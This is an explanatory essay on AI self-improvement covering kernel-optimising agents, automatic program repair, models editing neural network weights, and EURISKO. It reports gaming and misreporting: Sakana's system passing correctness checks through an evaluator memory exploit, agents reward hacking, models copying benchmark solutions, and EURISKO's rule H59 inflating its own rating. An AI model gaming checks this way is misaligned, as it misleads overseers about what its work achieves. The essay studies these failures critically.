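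Google reported *s* = 1.23 and a saving of 0.01. Since 1 − 1/1.23 is about 0.187, *p* must be 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. In a training run of 100 days, the kernel would have taken 5.3 days before the change and 4.3 days after it. ("23% faster" could also mean that the kernel takes 23% less time, in which case its share was about 4.3%.)

By the same arithmetic, the savings possible from this kernel are limited. Doubling its speed would save 2.7% of total training time, and making it a hundred times faster would save 5.3%. Repeating the same speedup also saves less each time, because the kernel takes up a smaller share of the run after each improvement. Making it 1.23 times faster again would save only 0.8%. Large savings require improving many parts of the program. If AlphaEvolve found ten parts like this one, it could save about 10%.

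Even a 1% cut in training time is valuable when a training run is expensive. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, the change counts as self-modification, though it is a weak form of self-improvement. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, so a more capable Gemini should help it find more improvements. But a shorter training run doesn't make Gemini more capable unless Google uses the saved time for further training, and 1% more training would probably improve Gemini too little to help AlphaEvolve noticeably.

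### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had announced a similar system three months earlier, on 20 February 2025. The AI CUDA Engineer takes a calculation written in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and looks for a faster version in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that language models first translate the PyTorch code into a working CUDA kernel. An evolutionary search then prompts the models with up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, to produce better ones. An archive of successful kernels supplies examples for related tasks.

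Sakana tested the AI CUDA Engineer on the 250 tasks in KernelBench, which include single operations, short sequences of operations, and whole networks. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52x on those and 1.34x on all 250. These gains are useful but modest, and the publicity was about the largest speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a news article by Gareth Halfacree, quotes the company's claim of kernels 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. On the project's web page, Lange and colleagues listed speedups of 381x for one operation and 147x for another.

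Sakana had published thousands of its kernels, so other people could run them. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, which reposts a news report, says that one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle bug in the code. Two days after the launch, Sakana acknowledged in a statement, preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, that the system had "found a way to 'cheat'". Sakana thanked a user called @main_horse for testing the kernels.

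The system had found what Sakana called a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, which sometimes let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's makers, describes a common trick of this kind. The evaluator runs the PyTorch version first, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. The program then marks that memory as free without erasing it. When the new kernel requests memory for its own answer, it may get the same piece, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that does nothing can then pass the check with an extremely short running time.

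This can happen by accident. A kernel with a bug that makes it skip half its work would normally fail the check, but with this fault in the evaluator it could pass. It would also look fast because it did less work, so the search would use it as an example for the next round.

METR had reported this kind of problem six days before Sakana's launch. It had thrown out a kernel that was far too fast, probably because the kernel had picked up the reference answer from memory. Sakana had also fixed one way its own system cheated, though it missed others. According to Halfacree's article, it had caught the system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run and had discarded those results before publishing.

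Sakana apologised, tightened the evaluator and promised to revise the paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* reports that Ha told Nikkei Asia the true improvement would probably be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That means speedups of 1.1x to 2x.

Sakana's original system could not speed up the training of AI models, though news reports often said it did. Training has a forward pass, in which the network produces an output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight. The system handled only the forward pass, which is enough for using a finished model but not for training one. It also relied on language models from other companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so even a real speedup would not have changed how those models were built.

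### Sakana's stricter benchmark

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues presented a new version of the system in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. Its average speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13x, but this fell to 1.49x when they removed nearly 90 tasks with serious flaws.

Some of the biggest speedups on the flawed tasks came from kernels that gave correct answers. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal. The PyTorch version builds the whole diagonal matrix and multiplies all the zeros. But the result is the other matrix with each row multiplied by a single number, so a kernel that does only this was 51 times faster. The speedup is misleading because a competent programmer would have quickly made the same change to the PyTorch code.

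Another task was pointless because its answer is always 1, whatever the input. The task ends with softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. An earlier step averages each list down to a single number, and the share of a single number is always 1. A kernel that simply wrote 1 as the answer was almost 124 times faster than PyTorch. Checking the kernel's outputs could not have caught this, because they were correct.

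Lange and colleagues built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels with different starting weights and input shapes, measures time in several ways, and covers both the forward and backward passes. They also had language models check each kernel for errors before running it, since compiling and testing a kernel takes at least a minute. These checks raised the share of valid forward kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%.

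The best forward kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch. Backward kernels, which training also needs, improved less. The search had timed kernels on one input shape, and some were overfitted to it. Kernels for two simple operations lost much of their advantage on other shapes, but a kernel for a block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

METR's experiment found that agents in 2025 could achieve similar speedups. METR removed 45 flawed tasks from KernelBench, added 14 based on recent models, and let its agent make up to 300 attempts at each. The best kernels for each task, chosen across several language models, gave an average speedup of 2.01x. This measure is generous because it keeps the best of many attempts and counts a failure as 1x. Ha's estimate, Sakana's corrected average and METR's result all suggest that the typical speedup over plain PyTorch was at most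 about twofold.

METR calculated that such gains would still cover the cost of optimising a task with OpenAI's o3-mini model if the kernel then ran for more than about 27 hours on one GPU. But METR's agents never matched the best human work. They couldn't meet new requirements by adapting FlashAttention 2, a well-known set of kernels for comparing the words in a text with each other.

### Kernel writing since then

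By 2026 agents were writing kernels that did well in competitions. UW SyFI's *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (2026) describes a winning entry from the University of Washington at a conference on machine learning systems. An agent wrote each kernel first in Triton, a simpler language, and then in CUDA. A profiling tool showed where the kernel was spending time, and the agent tried again. People steered the agent throughout. The team found that the work had shifted from writing code toward defining what "correct" and "fast" should mean.

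*Auto-research with codex*, by a programmer who writes as sankalp, reports a 232x speedup in another 2026 contest, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The task was to split a matrix into two simpler ones, called Q and R. The checker rebuilt Q and R from each kernel's output and tested them, then ranked kernels by their average time over many matrix sizes and levels of difficulty. The result is much better evidence than Sakana's 381x, but the ratio depends as much on how slow the contest's baseline was as on how fast the new kernel is.

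The choice of baseline also complicates the results of PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, which is unrelated to METR's agent of the same name. It produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks. On the 100 single-operation tasks, its kernels ran on average 1.56 times faster than code from PyTorch's own compiler with default settings. But compiled code isn't always faster than plain PyTorch, especially on simple operations, as Lange and colleagues pointed out in Sakana's first paper. Sakana's median speedup on these 100 tasks was 2.53x over the compiler and only 1.13x over plain PyTorch.

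Better agents still game the score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* treats this as a central failure mode of systems that repeatedly optimise code. Its experiments cover thousands of runs by three leading models, on kernels and other algorithms. The agents can see their results on one set of tasks, and the researchers judge the code on another, hidden set.

### Why AlphaEvolve's gains lasted

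AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer search in much the same way. Both show language models code that worked well earlier, prompt them to improve it and keep the best versions. Their results differ mostly because of what each system could change and how people tested the changes.

For Gemini's kernel, AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes. A bad choice would slow the kernel down, but no choice could make it skip the multiplication or reuse an old result, so running time was safe to minimise. The AI CUDA Engineer wrote entire kernels, so its evaluator had to reject every incorrect one. Such a search tries a great many kernels and keeps the fastest, which favours any that skip the work and still pass the evaluator.

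Narrow limits also rule out good ideas, and Google didn't always impose them. In another project, AlphaEvolve edited the low-level code that a compiler had produced for FlashAttention and made that kernel 32% faster. These edits could have broken the calculation, so the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The experts' confirmation is a much stronger guarantee than passing some tests, but it takes expert time for each change.

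AlphaEvolve was also compared with a stronger baseline, a heuristic that Google's engineers had tuned for daily use. KernelBench's baselines are mostly simple PyTorch code that nobody had tried hard to speed up, and METR warns that this makes the benchmark far easier than real kernel engineering. A 23% gain over Google's heuristic may well be a greater achievement than doubling the speed of KernelBench's code. Google also tested the heuristic AlphaEvolve found on input shapes from real work that were not used in the search, whereas KernelBench used one fixed shape per task.

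Simple arithmetic could have raised doubts about some of Sakana's figures before anyone ran the code. If a calculation needs at least 100 billion operations and the chip can do at most 50 trillion a second, no correct kernel can finish in less than two milliseconds. KernelBench's makers now publish guidelines for checking whether a claimed speedup makes sense. Timing a whole training program, as Anthropic does in one of its tests of new models, is another useful check, because a kernel that is fast only in a benchmark won't shorten the program's total running time.

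Designing a good evaluator takes a lot of work, even for experts in the subject. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. Many constraints became clear only after they saw early results.

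## Automatic debugging, from GenProg to models that edit their own weights

Automatic program repair looks for an edit that makes faulty code give correct results. A search for faster kernels can check each new version against the original, but in repair the original is wrong, so the search has to rely on tests that people wrote. These tests usually cover only part of what the software should do.

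### From a failing test to a patch

Suppose an online shop adds up its orders with this Python function:

```python
def total(prices, coupon=0):
    amount = sum(prices)
    if coupon > 0:
        amount = amount - coupon
    return amount
```

The shop's programmers have written two tests. One checks that items costing $6 and $5 come to $11 without a coupon, and the function passes. The other checks that the total isn't negative when a customer uses a $10 coupon on a $6 order. The function fails this test because it returns −$4.

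A repair program first looks for the faulty line. It runs the tests and records which lines each one uses, because a line that runs mostly in failing tests is a likely culprit. One common formula scores each line like this:

$$\text{suspicion}=\frac{f/F}{f/F+p/P}$$

*F* is the number of failing tests and *f* is how many of them run the line, and *P* and *p* are the same counts for passing tests. The subtraction runs only in the failing test, so its score is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The other lines run in both tests and score 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The repair program therefore starts with the subtraction.

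It then generates patches, which are small edits to the suspicious code, and runs all the tests on each patched copy. Patch A changes the subtraction to `amount = max(amount - coupon, 0)`, so the total cannot fall below zero. Patch B replaces the subtraction with `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. The customer with the $10 coupon pays $0 under patch A and the full $6 under patch B. Neither total is negative, so both patches pass the tests.

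But patch B makes every coupon worthless. It would have failed a third test checking that a $5 coupon cuts a $20 order to $15. Without that test, the repair program keeps whichever patch it tries first.

### GenProg and its re-examination

GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues introduced in 2009, is the best-known early repair program. It can delete, insert or replace a statement. It takes new statements from elsewhere in the same program, assuming that the programmers probably got the same thing right somewhere else. Like the evolutionary searches for network designs, it keeps a population of variants and builds new ones from those that pass the most tests. Because it can delete statements, it easily finds patches like patch B.

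At first, researchers judged these systems by how many bugs they could patch so that the program passed every test. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) calls such patches "plausible" and reserves "correct" for patches that make the program do what its developers intended. In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, and found that the overwhelming majority of the plausible patches were wrong. These patches had overfitted to the tests, which means they passed them without making the program behave as intended. Researchers seldom measured correctness until Smith and colleagues published their experiments on overfitting.

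Part of the trouble was the set of patches these systems could generate. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) concludes that it contained very few correct patches and many more wrong ones that passed the tests. If 20 wrong patches pass the tests for every correct one, a program that stops at the first passing patch will be right about once in 21 attempts. Allowing more kinds of edits adds correct patches to the set but also makes them harder to pick out. Later researchers therefore worked on the evaluator, generating extra test inputs or training models to predict which patches are correct.

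### Coding agents and SWE-bench

A coding agent built on a language model can read the bug report, search the project's files, run the code and write a fix as a programmer would, without having to shuffle existing statements. Its patches are much better than GenProg's, but researchers still mostly judge them by whether they pass tests.

The best-known collection of repair tasks is SWE-bench, released in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task comes from a real report that developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects later resolved. The agent gets the report and the code from before the developers' fix, but not the tests used to check its own fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and must keep passing, which guards against regressions, where a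 change breaks something that worked before. In 2024, experts reviewed 1,699 of the tasks for OpenAI and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. Robeyns and colleagues took their self-editing agent's repair tasks from this smaller set, called SWE-bench Verified.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026. On SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

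These figures don't mean that a project could use 80% of the patches. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Maintainers decide which proposed changes, called pull requests (PRs), go into a project. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests.

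The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. Because review is inconsistent, METR measured the models against that 68% rather than 100%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the agents' passing patches were not good enough to merge. Some had only style problems, but others broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem.

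METR warns against reading this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may well do better. The maintainers also had to judge old issues without running the usual automatic checks. But the experiment does show that passing the tests is still weak evidence that a patch is right, which is a milder form of what Qi and colleagues found about GenProg.

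The tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix failed if it used any other name.

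That 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks in the audit, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole collection. If they were all impossible, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to it. But some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. While working on one, it recalled the project's release notes, which named a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

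OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Many tests were again too strict, but engineers also judged that the tests for 9.4% of the tasks checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The top score of 80.3% was also a warning sign. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of 70%, so the top model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

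For an agent that repairs its own code, accepting a bad patch is usually worse than rejecting a good one, because the bad patch becomes part of the program that writes the next patch, while the rejection wastes only one attempt.

### A large model repairs a small one

Some of a language model's faults are in its weights rather than in any code. In November 2026, two groups showed that a language model can sometimes find and correct such a fault without retraining.

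Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT described the first case in a blog post on 2 November. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model that often got stuck repeating itself on maths problems. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, explains that Astra could study the weights in Python and run the small model in up to 50 rounds, but could not train it. Astra traced the repetition to a signal from two of the model's layers, then weakened the signal by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

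After the edit, the share of the model's answers to these problems that hit the length limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33.1%. The share of correct answers rose by 40 points, which suggests that the model could already solve many of the problems but couldn't stop writing. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, also explain the gain this way, citing a critic's finding that the gain shrinks sharply when the model uses different settings to sample its words.

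The MIT group tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself. Its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the gain was small because the model's mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, with no single local cause that an edit could remove.

Astra can also write the weights of a small network from scratch, which seems to work best when the task has simple rules. Goworek and colleagues had it write networks that play a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Two language models then translated one of these networks into Python programs, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested, so the network was in effect a short program written as weights. Recognising handwritten digits is much harder to reduce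 to rules, and Astra's networks were right only 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. Most of what a language model can do is probably more like recognising digits than playing Breakout, so it would be difficult to write better weights for one by hand.

Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* points out that the models Astra worked on were thousands of times smaller than Astra. The MIT experiment therefore did not show whether a model could repair a network as complicated as its own.

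### A model edits itself

Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had done this. In each session, the model received its weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python workspace. It could run code up to 200 times and run the edited or unedited weights up to 20 times, either to answer batches of problems or to read the hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The workspace blocked gradients and optimizers, the standard tools of training, so the model had to choose every change itself. Its edits went into a separate copy, so its own weights stayed the same throughout.

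In one session, the model started from a report that 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of those that finished were right. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it had trouble stopping. It compared the average hidden state of 20 finished answers with that of 20 unfinished ones, and the difference gave it a direction, *u*. It then edited the matrices through which a layer writes its output, using the rule

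$$W' = W-\alpha\,u\,u^{\top}W$$

Suppose a layer's output is (10, 4), *u* is (1, 0) and α is 0.05. The edited layer's output is (9.5, 4), so the part along *u* shrinks by 5% and the rest stays the same.

The model first edited late layers, where the two kinds of answers differed most, and did worse. A 5% reduction at layer 8 did better in all three of its tests, so it submitted that edit. Its accuracy on its own practice problems had risen by 7.3 points. On 490 problems it had never seen, with a longer limit on each answer, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%.

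Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard by testing the model's chosen edit once on practice problems it could not see. After seeing the result, the model could submit the edit or withdraw it. It submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. In three of those five, it had already rejected every edit it had tried, and in the other two the check had shown a gain of only 0.2 points.

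The three submitted edits raised accuracy on the 490 unseen problems to 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The best edit simply added 0.5 to one group of weights in all 48 of the model's linear attention layers. According to the model's explanation, this makes the layers' running summary of the text fade faster, so long reasoning is less likely to get stuck.

The check on reserved problems predicted these gains only roughly. It showed an improvement of 2.5 points both for the best edit and for the one that added only about half a point on the final test, a gain small enough to be chance. The check limited answers to a much shorter length than the final test did, which may explain some of the mismatch.

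The accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, as Fan and colleagues write, but this depends on the order of the edits. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before it. If the best edit had come first and the weakest last, accuracy would have risen to 63.8% and then fallen to 57.8%. Because no session started from an edited model, the experiment doesn't show whether a repaired model is better at repairing itself.

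The reported gains also come only from maths problems, and a change to 48 layers could easily affect other abilities. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models edit weights, found that the models still lack the precision to fix faults without causing serious damage elsewhere. Fan and colleagues recommend testing every self-edited model for safety as well as accuracy, then having a person confirm it before anyone uses it.

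Three smaller models from the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model wrote code that mostly didn't run, and it never made an edit. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights. Its tests showed that the edited version solved nothing, but it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not detect a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

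Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because each smaller model had only one reported session on its own weights, and that session allowed long answers, which slowed testing. Under the same conditions, the 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit. It succeeded only when a lower limit on answer length let it run more tests.

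### Repairing deliberate damage

When a model fails to improve itself, there may be no fault that an edit could fix, so Fan and colleagues created one. They took a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model and replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the originals. The copy could no longer solve any problems. They then gave it to the undamaged model, which had to find the fault and was told only that some values were corrupted.

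The model first edited the earliest layers, which didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each of many matrices with the median size of the weights in that matrix. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix, and at most about 162 times the median in the others. The model capped the extreme weights at 15 times the median in the damaged matrix and 19 others.

The repair's 20 changes raised the damaged copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the other 19 had made the repair worse. The full repair also helped with images, although the model had tested it only on text. Across six image tests, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the original 84.3%.

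This is a fairer comparison with the smaller models, which had the same limit on answer length and repaired nothing. But the damage was easy to spot, because only very large errors broke the model, and those stand out in simple statistics. When Fan and colleagues had earlier tried noise 20 or 60 times the normal spread, the model remained about as accurate as before.

An ordinary program can compute those statistics. In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) argues that a language model is unnecessary for repairs like these. Yao's fixed procedure measures how extreme the weights in each matrix are, limits the outliers, tests the result and undoes the change if it doesn't help. For models like Qwen3.5, it can also adjust the group of weights that Fan and colleagues changed in their best edit. When the procedure had to choose a repair without knowing the kind of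 fault, it succeeded in 83.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a 27-billion-parameter language model with the same tools.

Yao also calls the language model's scripts brittle, citing the five withdrawn sessions. This seems unfair, since Yao's own procedure also withdraws edits that don't help. Yao could also draw on Fan and colleagues' results when designing the procedure. It shows that software can carry out such repairs once people know what to look for, but it doesn't show how well the software would handle an unfamiliar fault.

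It is also unclear how well the language models understood what they were repairing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may find a useful edit by search without understanding the network. Fan and colleagues' model did more than guess, because it measured its hidden states before choosing a direction, but it settled on layer 8 after its edits elsewhere had failed. Whether the model understood the network doesn't affect its accuracy after the edit, but it matters if people want to rely on the model's explanation of what an edit does.

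### How much a repair can add

Debugging restores behaviour that people intended a system to have. Patch A makes the shop's coupons work properly but adds no new features. The gain from a repair can't be larger than the loss the fault was causing.

The self-edited models fit this pattern closely. Fan and colleagues give the share of answers that ran out of tokens, so it is possible to work out how often the finished answers were right:

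| Version of the 27-billion model | Answers that finished | Correct answers | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86% |
| Second-best edit | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Best edit | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86% |

The edits let more answers finish, but the share of finished answers that were correct stayed at about 86%, so the model seems to have become better at stopping but not at maths.

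Yao proves a related limit for edits to a single linear layer. Such an edit can only recombine what the earlier layers have computed. If those layers produce the same numbers for two different problems, the edited layer will also produce the same output for both, whatever the edit. Making the network distinguish the problems requires changing the earlier layers, usually by training.

No single multiplier describes the gain from debugging, though Turchin guessed that optimisation and debugging might double a system's power. Qwen3.5-0.8B's score rose sixfold because one fault had been spoiling most of its answers. The same fault spoiled only a third of the 27-billion-parameter model's answers. Even an edit that made all of those answers finish correctly would raise its accuracy only from 57.2% to 90.8%, a factor of about 1.6.

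## Programs that write their own subprograms, from EURISKO to coding agents

To gain new abilities, a system has to add code, often as subprograms, because a repair only restores abilities lost to a fault. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat began developing at Stanford University in 1976, did this decades before language models. Its subprograms were heuristics, or rules of thumb, and some of these rules wrote other rules.

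### Rules as editable objects

EURISKO grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program for exploring mathematics. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM started with 115 concepts about sets and, by modifying and combining them, arrived at numbers, arithmetic and primes. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat blamed AM's rules, which he had written for sets and which the program could not replace.

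Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stores every rule in the same form as a concept, as a record with named slots. In a rule's record, one slot holds a quick test of whether the rule might apply, another holds a slower test of whether it really does, and others hold the actions to take. A slot called Worth holds a rating, from 0 to 1,000, of how useful the rule or concept is. Because rules and concepts have the same form, a rule that can modify a concept can also modify a rule.

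Lenat gives the example of a rule called H12. EURISKO had used H12 successfully many times, and another rule recommended generalising anything with such a record. H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND, so EURISKO made a copy that joined them with OR. The copy passed the quick test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions. Most of the new rules were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the rule about AND and OR and a variant of one other.

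EURISKO rarely produced useful new rules. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered 1,000 new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable new rules. It could also edit the code that chose its next task, but Lenat reports that this always caused bugs.

### The fleet battles

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A fleet could have up to 100 different ships, each with about 50 features to choose, so no computer could try every combination. Lenat gave EURISKO 146 concepts from the rulebooks, such as armour and types of weapon, and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships to start from.

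EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions and compared the winner with the loser. It then wrote several candidate rules that would each have favoured the winning design, and checked them against its records of earlier battles. If more than one rule passed, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. According to Johnson, EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles.

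EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank only 5 of the enemy's 20. After four exchanges, it still had 46 ships and the enemy had one. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

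Many of EURISKO's ideas exploited loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat was happy with this because he wanted to win the tournament, not to learn about real naval warfare.

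The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast, unarmoured ships. It reused some of its more general rules, including one that recommended nearly extreme design choices. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, which would have been too little time for EURISKO to find a winning fleet in the first year. This suggests that the stored rules saved a lot of time, though Lenat did not report a run without them for comparison. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won again, so he stopped entering.

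Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%. Each morning he read through the night's results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. Ren and colleagues cite a 1987 criticism that EURISKO relied heavily on its user in this way and had no fully automatic way to decide which rules deserved credit.

### The rule with a worth of 999

One of EURISKO's first new rules, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see what was so good about it. He eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This raised its rating even though it had discovered nothing.

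H59 is a simple case of gaming the score. EURISKO produced many rules and favoured those with high ratings, so a rule that happened to raise its own rating would do well without needing to understand the rating system or want a high rating.

The problem was hard to fix because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard that Lenat added. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it. Another new rule told EURISKO to delete every rule that it had written. This rule happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted, which stopped the deletions.

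EURISKO also damaged the system it ran on. While studying Lisp, the programming language it was written in, it worked out the concept of an atom, a basic item such as a name or number. It then overwrote data that Lisp stored with atoms, which Lenat said let it "destroy its environment".

EURISKO is an early counterexample to Turchin's view that subprograms are hard to write, and he himself mentions it as a system that can modify itself without general intelligence. But most of the rules it wrote were useless, and a few were harmful.

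### Why the method stalled

Lenat first explains why AM succeeded. AM made new concepts by changing the short pieces of Lisp that defined old ones. For example, the definition of "a set of sets" takes about two lines, and replacing "set" with "list" gives a working definition of "a list of lists". Mathematicians had helped to shape Lisp, so common mathematical ideas are short in it, and a small change to one often gives another sensible idea.

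Lenat expected the same method to work on rules, but the results were terrible. A rule's conditions or actions could run to more than a page of Lisp, and a random change to that much code nearly always broke it. Over six years, he divided the rules among more and more specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Random changes then began to produce useful rules. Lenat and John Seely Brown developed this explanation further in their 1984 paper, *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*.

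The remedy needed extending, because new subjects needed new kinds of slot. On average, EURISKO had to define one for every seven rules it found. It could define some of them automatically. For instance, when its records of computer chips listed hundreds of parts, it split the parts slot into separate slots for wires, gates and so on.

Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, found another obstacle. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argues that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use each new concept as material for the next. AM had arrived at numbers by replacing every item in a list with the same mark, which made all lists of five items identical. AM used this procedure only once. The procedure could recognise only a few simple relations between lists, and its results had no structure it could work on further.

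These accounts are plausible, but other researchers had little chance to test them. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. Haase was kinder, noting that most AI projects got no follow-up at all. Lenat kept EURISKO's code largely to himself, and his papers left out many technical details. The code of both programs was not found until November 2023, according to White_Flame in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*.

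### When a subprogram is worth keeping

EURISKO rated its rules by their past success, which H59 could fake. Library learning uses a different measure, the length of code. It looks for the collection of subprograms, or library, that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\text{total length}=\text{length of the library}+\sum_i \text{length of program } i \text{ written with the library}$$

Suppose six programs contain the same 10-symbol routine. Writing it out each time takes 60 symbols. If the library defines it once and gives it a one-symbol name, the definition takes 10 symbols and the six uses take 6, for a total of 16. A routine that only one program uses isn't worth adding, since it would take 11 symbols instead of 10.

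The routine doesn't have to be identical in every program. One program might double every number in a list while another adds 1 to every number. The library can store the shared part, "do this to every number", and let each program supply the operation. If each of the six uses needs one extra symbol to specify its operation, the total rises from 16 to 22, which is still far below 60.

Shorter programs are also easier to find. Suppose a system builds programs from 10 basic functions and needs one 14 symbols long. There are 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, possible strings of that length. If the library already contains a routine that replaces 10 of the 14 symbols, the program shrinks to 5 symbols chosen from 11 functions, and there are only 11⁵, or 161,051, possibilities. Lenat got much the same benefit from shortening his rules.

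But every function added to the library gives the search more options. If the library grew from 10 functions to 20, the number of five-symbol strings would rise from 100,000 to 3.2 million. A rarely useful function would slow every later search, so the formula also counts the length of the library.

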